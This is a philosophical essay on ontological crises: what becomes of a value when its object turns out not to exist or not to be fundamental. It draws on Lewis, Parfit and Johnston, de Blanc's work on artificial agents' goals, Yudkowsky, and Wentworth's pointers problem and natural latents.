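This limit affects values more directly than the others considered so far. In an infinite world, someone who cares only about total happiness may find that this value gives her no reason to choose one option over another, although it would guide her well in a finite world. But she can still care about each person she can help.

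### Lewis's other worlds

In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. On this view, "actual" works like "here" and refers to the speaker's world. Robert Adams asked what would then be wrong with bringing about an evil, since it will happen in some other world if it doesn't happen in this one. If every possible good and evil exists somewhere, nothing anyone does can change the total.

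This goes further than infinitarian paralysis. In an infinite universe, feeding a child still makes the universe better for somebody. But the whole system of worlds couldn't have been different, so no better or worse version of it is possible. Lewis accepted this and said it is futile to want the system to be one way rather than another.

Lewis answered that our wants are usually about ourselves and our own world. A woman who buys a lottery ticket knows that someone will win, but she wants to be the one who does. He thought that moral aims are similar, and that evils in other worlds are "neither here nor there". The problem arises only for a very pure utilitarian, who wants as much good as possible no matter where it is or who enjoys it. Lewis called our moral aims "egocentric", but Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis meant this broadly enough to include concern for one's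 family, one's country or everyone on the planet.

Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, finds it strange for Lewis to say that we are responsible only for people in our own world, because people also say they are responsible only for their own when they don't want to help the poor abroad. He thinks Lewis didn't need this claim. Suppose Righty is drowning and Roz, the only person who can save her, walks past. Roz excuses herself by saying that her counterpart, the person most like her in another world, will row out to a drowning child there. On Lewis's theory, this just means that Roz *could* have saved Righty. Since we blame her for that very reason, it hardly excuses her.

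Mark Heller, who invented Roz, thinks modal realism has worse consequences. He imagines another woman, Lisa, beside another drowning child on a distant planet. A physical link between the two women's brains ensures that exactly one of them attempts a rescue, so one child will live and one will drown whatever Roz chooses. Heller doubts that Roz would then have a clear duty to save Righty, and he thinks modal realism would put all of us in her position. Cresswell agrees with him about this case, but replies that the distant planet is part of the actual world, whereas a drowning in another world is only a possible drowning.

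The reply works if Lewis is entitled to that distinction, and Cresswell admits that Lewis may not be. Lewis's other worlds contain children of flesh and blood, and it is hard to think of their drowning as merely possible just because they have no connection to us in space or time. Someone who believes in these worlds might do better to rely on Lewis's own answer, which is that Roz can't change how many children drown across all the worlds, but she can make sure Righty isn't one of them.

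## What happens to a value when the thing valued turns out not to exist?

A woman on a riverbank may doubt that rescuing a child changes the total amount of good across all possible worlds, but she can see that there is a child in the water. For some values, people can't even see that the thing they value exists. They care about the fate of souls, a self that stays the same all their lives, or God's approval, and some later conclude that no such thing exists.

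Suppose Ana promised to burn a box of her brother's diaries unread. She believed at the time that his soul would watch her and suffer if she read them, and this was her main reason for keeping the promise. While the box is still unopened, she stops believing in souls. Her mistake about souls is different from burning the wrong box, because in that case the diaries existed and a phone call could have put things right.

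She can drop the value and stop caring about her brother's peace. She can keep it and conclude that nobody will ever satisfy it. Or she can transfer it to something real, such as the wishes her brother had while he was alive.

Dropping a value usually leads to the same choices as calling it unsatisfiable. Suppose that if there are souls, burning the diaries unread is worth 10 and reading them is worth 0. If there are no souls, someone who has dropped the value gives both acts 0, while someone who calls it unsatisfiable might give both −10. Either way, the two acts are equal if there are no souls, so if Ana thinks souls exist with probability *p*, the expected value of burning the diaries is 10*p* higher than that of reading them. If her curiosity makes reading worth 1 more, and she has no other reason to keep her word, she should read them once *p* falls below 0.1.

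Whether a person drops a value or mourns that it is unsatisfied matters if somebody could supply what is missing. If engineers found a way for minds to survive death, a person who had been mourning the unsatisfied value would have a strong reason to welcome the discovery that a person who had dropped the value would lack.

Ana's old value satisfies the aboutness claim, at least if souls are possible, because it favours some ways the world could be over others. But it doesn't favour any of her actual options, so she still has to decide whether to carry it over to something else.

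### What a self consists of

Philosophers have argued about this most fully in the case of the self. If you heard that someone in your hospital would have a painful operation tomorrow, you would want to know whether it would be you, and the answer seems to matter in a way no other detail does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* states the ordinary view that my special concern for some future person is justified only if he will be me.

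Many people also think that being the same person over time depends on something deep, like a soul, which is either there tomorrow or not. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares this with being a person at all. Most of us think that being a person, as opposed to a mere animal, just is having certain more specific properties, such as rationality, which a creature can have to different degrees. Parfit thought that being the *same* person over time likewise consists in facts about a body and brain, and in psychological links such as memories, intentions and character traits. He thought that once we know all of these, there is no further fact to discover.

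He concluded that identity is not what matters. In one of his arguments, he imagines surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet the operation hardly seems as bad as death. If only one half had survived, we would say he had survived, and it is odd to think he loses everything because the other half survived too.

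Parfit's other argument is more general, and Mark Johnston calls it the "argument from below". It goes roughly like this:

1. The fact that a future person will be me just consists in lower-level facts about bodies, brains and psychological links.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can have any importance.
3. So the fact that a future person will be me has no importance of its own.
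4. So I have reason for special concern about that person only if the lower-level facts, considered in themselves, give me one.

Parfit thought that the psychological links matter and that keeping the same body matters much less. Since the links weaken over the years, he thought we could reasonably care less about ourselves in the distant future. He also took seriously the more extreme view that without a deep further fact, nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future. In terms of Ana's three options, the extreme view drops the value and Parfit's own view carries part of it over.

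### Johnston's objection

Johnston accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that there are no souls, but he thinks the second step proves far too much. In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), he applies it to everything else people care about.

1. Suppose that every fact in the world consists in facts about fundamental particles.
2. No fact about particles matters in itself. Nobody minds whether an electron is here or a little to the left.
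3. If a fact that consists in others can't have any importance of its own, then pain, friendship and justice have none.
4. So nothing matters.

We shouldn't accept this conclusion just because physics turns out to be complete. Johnston therefore rejects Parfit's principle and proposes that facts can also matter because of the larger facts they make up. An arrangement of particles in a patient's nerves matters because it makes up his pain. In the same way, the links between Ana today and Ana tomorrow may matter because they make up her survival, even if none of them matters on its own.

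Parfit replied that Johnston had stretched the principle beyond the cases it was meant for. Suppose we know where every tree on a hill stands and then ask whether the trees form a wood. We would learn only how people use the word "wood". Parfit thought that questions about personal identity are like this once we know the other facts. Pain is different, since someone could know where every particle is and still be unable to work out, from the meaning of "pain" alone, that anybody is suffering. Because what matters is reality and not our words for it, the principle applies only when the higher-level fact is a matter of how we describe lower-level facts.

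This reply avoids the conclusion that nothing matters, but it may not save the argument about the self. Ana's promise consists in her brother asking, her saying yes and each of them understanding what the other meant. Calling this a promise adds only a word. None of these facts matters much alone, but together they seem to matter a good deal. Parfit could agree, since his principle lets the lower-level facts matter *together*. But then a defender of ordinary concern can say the same about the facts that make up Ana's survival.

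Johnston responds similarly to the imaginary operation. He thinks it would be reasonable for the patient to extend his concern to both of the people who wake up, because the case is so close to ordinary survival. Extending his concern in this way doesn't show that he was never concerned with survival itself in ordinary cases. Similarly, a father who grows to love his stepchildren as his own wasn't wrong to think he had loved his first child as his child.

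Parfit and Johnston also disagree about why people care about their future. Parfit thinks most people believe in a deep further fact and care partly because of this belief, so losing it removes a reason to care. Johnston thinks the belief contributes very little to this concern. A patient who dreads the surgeon's knife didn't first persuade himself that he has a soul, and he won't dread it less after reading Parfit. Johnston seems right about this dread, but other concerns plainly rest on a theory, as Ana's did when she thought her brother's soul was watching.

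A later dispute, about *personites*, makes Johnston's position harder to maintain. Personites are like people but shorter-lived. One might have begun when Ana was born and be due to end next Friday, sharing all her matter and thoughts until then. If Ana spends this week learning Portuguese for a holiday in August, the personite does the work but ends before the holiday. Johnston argues that there are no personites, because they would have the same moral status as people, which he finds untenable. In *Johnston versus Johnston*, Kowalczyk (2022) draws on the earlier debate with Parfit to argue that Johnston's reasoning fails, and that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites do have that status. If we can still care about people after learning that they consist of particles, it is natural to ask why we couldn't still care about them after learning that they overlap with personites.

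### De Blanc's corridor

Someone building an artificial agent can't rely on the agent's good sense to decide what happens to its goal when the thing it values turns out not to exist. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things it believes exist. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces its physics with a quantum theory whose basic terms don't include atoms, its goal is no longer defined for the states it now believes in.

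De Blanc's method is to translate the new states back into the old ones. Let U be a utility function that scores the states of the old model. If a map φ takes each state *s* of the new model to a state of the old one, the agent can give *s* the score U(φ(*s*)). The map may be uncertain, in which case φ gives each old state *t* a probability, φ(*t* | *s*), and the score becomes an average:

U_new(*s*) = Σ U(*t*) · φ(*t* | *s*).

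De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program found a map that matches the old ends to the new ends and splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places.

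He considers only the goal of reaching the right end. The last two columns of this table show his map applied to two other goals, with rounded figures.

| New place | Old place | Goal: the right end | Goal: the third place | Goal: as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

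The result for the first goal is what most people would expect. But for an agent that wanted to stand in the third place, the best spot is now the fourth. This is not a mistake, though it looks like one. The old third place was also second from the right, as the fourth is now, and the agent had never needed to decide which of these it cared about.

The third goal changes more subtly. In the old corridor, each step to the right was worth 1, so the agent was indifferent between getting a place for certain and tossing a fair coin for the places on either side of it. Now the fourth place is worth 2, while a coin toss between the third and fifth is worth 2.25 on average. The agent will choose the coin toss, although nobody intended it to prefer gambling.

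To choose the map, de Blanc also looks for a second one, ψ, that goes from the old model to the new, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Let Tˣ be a table of the probabilities of moving from place to place when the agent does *x*, and A a table of what it would see in each place. The program makes this total as small as it can:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the two models exchanged.

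D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero if they match. The first term compares two ways of predicting a step. The agent can use the new model directly, or it can translate its position into the old model, predict the step there and translate the result back. If it steps right from the third place in the new model, the direct prediction is that it will certainly reach the fourth. The prediction through the old model gives it only a 36 per cent chance of landing there, with 50 per cent for the fifth place and 14 per cent for staying put. A corridor with four places can't reproduce one with five exactly, so the program uses the closest match it can find.

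De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc", and several parts of it are arbitrary. The program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps, so different runs sometimes get stuck on different answers, and he reports the best of ten. The formula weights errors about movement and sight equally, which has no basis in the goal. The method works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same senses and actions, and it is too slow for large models.

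The method also uses only the structure of the two models. If the programmers wanted the agent in the third position because there is a fire door there, the right translation is wherever the door is, and comparing the corridors can't reveal that. The method can't report failure either, because it translates every new state into a mixture of old ones. If the old model contained souls, the agent will treat something in the new model as a soul, however little it resembles one.

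### Is it a crisis for human beings?

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) thinks people face the same problem. He imagines a robot that finds loose change around its owner's house. It models the world as a collection of coins, sofas and pets, until a prankster gives it a model based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives something else.

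According to Dai, people also divide the world into a few basic kinds of thing: themselves, other people and "dumb matter". We treat the amount of pain somebody is in as a label attached to that person, and someone can be selfish just by caring more about the object labelled "self". Physics contains no such labels. We get by because we keep the everyday picture and use physics for special purposes, such as working out how long a battery will last, so we never have to say which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that this will still work if minds can be copied thousands of times or merged into groups with no clear boundaries.

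He also asks what would be wrong with concluding that there is no solution. Evolution put our everyday picture together piecemeal, and perhaps no translation of it into physics is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, in which case they would be right to feel some despair.

One commenter replied that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard for him to eat them. Another distinguished finding out that something isn't *fundamental* from finding out that it isn't *real*, which seems to be the most important distinction here. Ghosts aren't real, while apples, pain and perhaps selves just aren't fundamental. If something real makes them up, then someone who values them already values something real, even if nobody can describe it in the language of physics.

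This distinction also counts against Dai's view of religion. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is very like a world of people and matter with zero gods. But how much someone's picture of the world changes is a poor guide to how much value they lose. Quantum theory changed nearly everything in physics but hardly anyone's reasons for acting. A monk who has spent forty years trying to please God may lose most of his reasons for acting when he gives up that one belief.

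A commenter described the most extreme case, in which someone derives every duty from the one principle that we should do what God wants. If God turns out not to exist, that person has no principles left. Dai doubts that anyone lives by such a system, and he is probably right that most believers would also feed a hungry child for the child's sake.

### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky recommends carrying values over to a new understanding of the world whenever possible. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, as people value their friends' happiness. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members are horrified, believing this means that heat does not exist and that their nerves have been deceiving them. The others reply that the bath water is as hot as ever, and that they now know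 what its heat consists of.

He points out that "there is really no such thing as heat" mixes a claim about physics with a claim about value. Physics shows that heat isn't basic, but not that heat would have to be basic to be worth having. This objection is close to Johnston's and equally good. If warmth can be worth wanting at all, it is hard to see why being made of parts would make it not worth wanting.

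Yudkowsky compares three agents. The first has warm feelings about warmth and is confused about what to do with them. The second has lost all interest in warmth, and the third values disordered motion as the first valued warmth. The second and third are both consistent and neither wants to become the other, so the first agent can't choose between them on grounds of consistency. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that logic requires the rescue. He appeals to what the first agent already feels, and suggests that it isn't very sensible to end up caring about nothing. This appeal is honest and probably the best anyone can do, but it won't persuade someone who finds the second agent's indifference more attractive.

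The advice is more complicated when the feeling has become tied to a false theory. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. When it learned that caloric doesn't exist, it could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it would do better to go back to the feeling about warmth that it had before the theory, and connect that with what heat really is. He says much the same about people who believed that "good" means whatever God wants. They could look for the closest thing to a God, but he expects most of them to prefer going back to what moved them before the theory.

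For Ana, the nearest substitute for a watching soul might be a neighbour looking in through the window, but nobody would think that her duty now concerns the neighbour. If she goes back to what she felt before she thought about souls, she may find that she simply didn't want to betray him. That concern is about what he asked and what she does, which are both real.

It isn't always clear how far back to go. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology, which held that God created all souls equal and loved them equally, seems to have helped turn people against slavery. If we discarded every conviction that a false belief helped to produce, we might lose some of our best ones, but if we kept them all, we would keep a great deal of cruelty that people once justified by their ideas of hell. Yudkowsky leaves this open, though he suggests asking what you would have come to value if you had always known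 the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it. This test works well for heat but less well for the diaries. A sister brought up without any idea of souls might have valued her brother's privacy more, or might have read the diaries without hesitation, and it is hard to say why either upbringing should settle what Ana does now.

When the thing valued turns out not to exist, more than one real thing may be able to take its place. If a species valued heat, and used one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli, it would have to decide whether it valued both once it discovered that they are physically quite different. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticises the usual choice of examples, in which it is fairly obvious how people would want the crisis resolved, and offers one where the blogger doesn't know what he would want.

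### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth claims that human values are functions of what statisticians call *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Most of what people care about, such as trees and other people, appears in their model of the world as a latent variable, because they infer it from sensation.

People want things actually to be so, as Nozick's deceived man did, but they can only want things in terms of their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth even calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

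Suppose Anton believes that a ghost lives in his house. He puts out milk for it, and he wants it to be happy, which is more than wanting to believe that it is. If a machine meant to help Anton adopts his model of the world, it will make bad predictions and waste milk. If it uses a better model, that model contains no ghost, so Anton's value has no input. The *pointers problem* is to say what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the variables in someone's model, and what "corresponds" means.

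A commenter on Dai's essay had suggested that we can get a function from the world to values by joining two processes, the one by which the world produces Anton's picture of it and the one by which that picture produces his judgement about how good things are. If *m* takes each state of the world to Anton's picture of it, and U scores the picture, his value for a state *w* is U(*m*(*w*)). This gives every state a score, but the wrong one, because *m* includes all the mistakes Anton makes in forming his beliefs. If his nephew plays a recording of contented sighs in the attic, Anton's picture will contain a happy ghost and the score will go up. We would need to replace *m* with a process that corrects his mistakes, and the corrected process would leave out the ghost.

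Wentworth agrees that some variables correspond to nothing, and "type error" is too strong for those that correspond to something. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even aliens with a very different science could notice it, since they could learn something about one tree by examining another.

Abram Demski, another researcher on the problem, replied that nobody should impose a general solution from outside. People already have experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, and a helper should learn how they would *endorse* dealing with such cases, which may differ from how they actually deal with them. Wentworth accepts that this is necessary for cases like the ghost, but still hopes for a general method of matching variables that mostly works and that reports an error when it fails instead of returning a wrong answer. De Blanc's method doesn't report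 such errors. Demski's point seems right for Anton, who might want to give up the milk or to continue it in memory of his wife, who started the custom, because a map between models couldn't make that choice for him.

### When two models share a concept

More recent work gives a partial answer to the question of when matching is possible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by quite different latent variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second happens to use. The answer is that her variable, Λ, must meet two conditions:

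- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any fair-sized portion of it, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of another some distance away. This helps explain why heat was so easy to rescue. A chemist who believed in caloric would agree with a modern physicist about the thermometer readings at both ends of a room, so we can keep the chemist's concept of temperature even though caloric fluid doesn't exist.

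The conditions are sufficient because, if the second agent's variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, it must determine whatever the two have in common. That includes Λ, which can be recovered from either of them. The conditions are also necessary, because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanatory variable, so the first agent needs a variable that can be recovered from each.

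Anton's ghost is an example of how the theorem applies to values. Suppose he believes the stairs creak and the pipes knock on nights when the ghost is restless, and that the house is silent on other nights. His plumber thinks the cold causes both noises. X₁ is whether the stairs creak, and X₂ is whether the pipes knock. We can infer from either one alone whether Anton's ghost is restless, and once we know that, we learn nothing more about one noise from the other. "The ghost is restless" is therefore a natural latent, and it translates perfectly into the plumber's "the night is cold".

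But Anton wanted the ghost not to suffer, and the translation turns this into a wish for warm nights. Better insulation would satisfy that wish completely, but he would surely say it isn't what he meant. The theorem guarantees that each setting of the variable has a counterpart, but not that the translation preserves what made the variable worth caring about. Here that was somebody's suffering, which added nothing to the predictions about stairs and pipes.

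The guarantee also weakens quickly when the evidence is noisy. Suppose half of all nights are cold, and each noise correctly indicates whether the night is cold nine times out of ten. Hearing the stairs then leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the night is cold, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the uncertainty left after translation is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, so here it is 0 + 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, hardly better than guessing. Larger batches of evidence help. In their example, a woman tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and asks, for each batch, whether heads or tails came up more often. The error in redundancy is only 0.058 bits, and the bound is about 0.12 bits.

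Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. We can read Parfit's puzzles about the self as examples of this, although Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss them. In ordinary life we can tell who will wake up in a hospital bed tomorrow either by following the body or by asking what the patient remembers. The two methods agree, so nobody has to decide which one they care about. Suppose a machine destroys Ana's body and builds a copy in another room, with all her memories. We would say that Ana is gone if we followed the body, but that she is in the other room if we went by the memories. There is no longer a single variable that we can infer from either one alone. Her friends could agree on all the physical facts and still not know whether to grieve.
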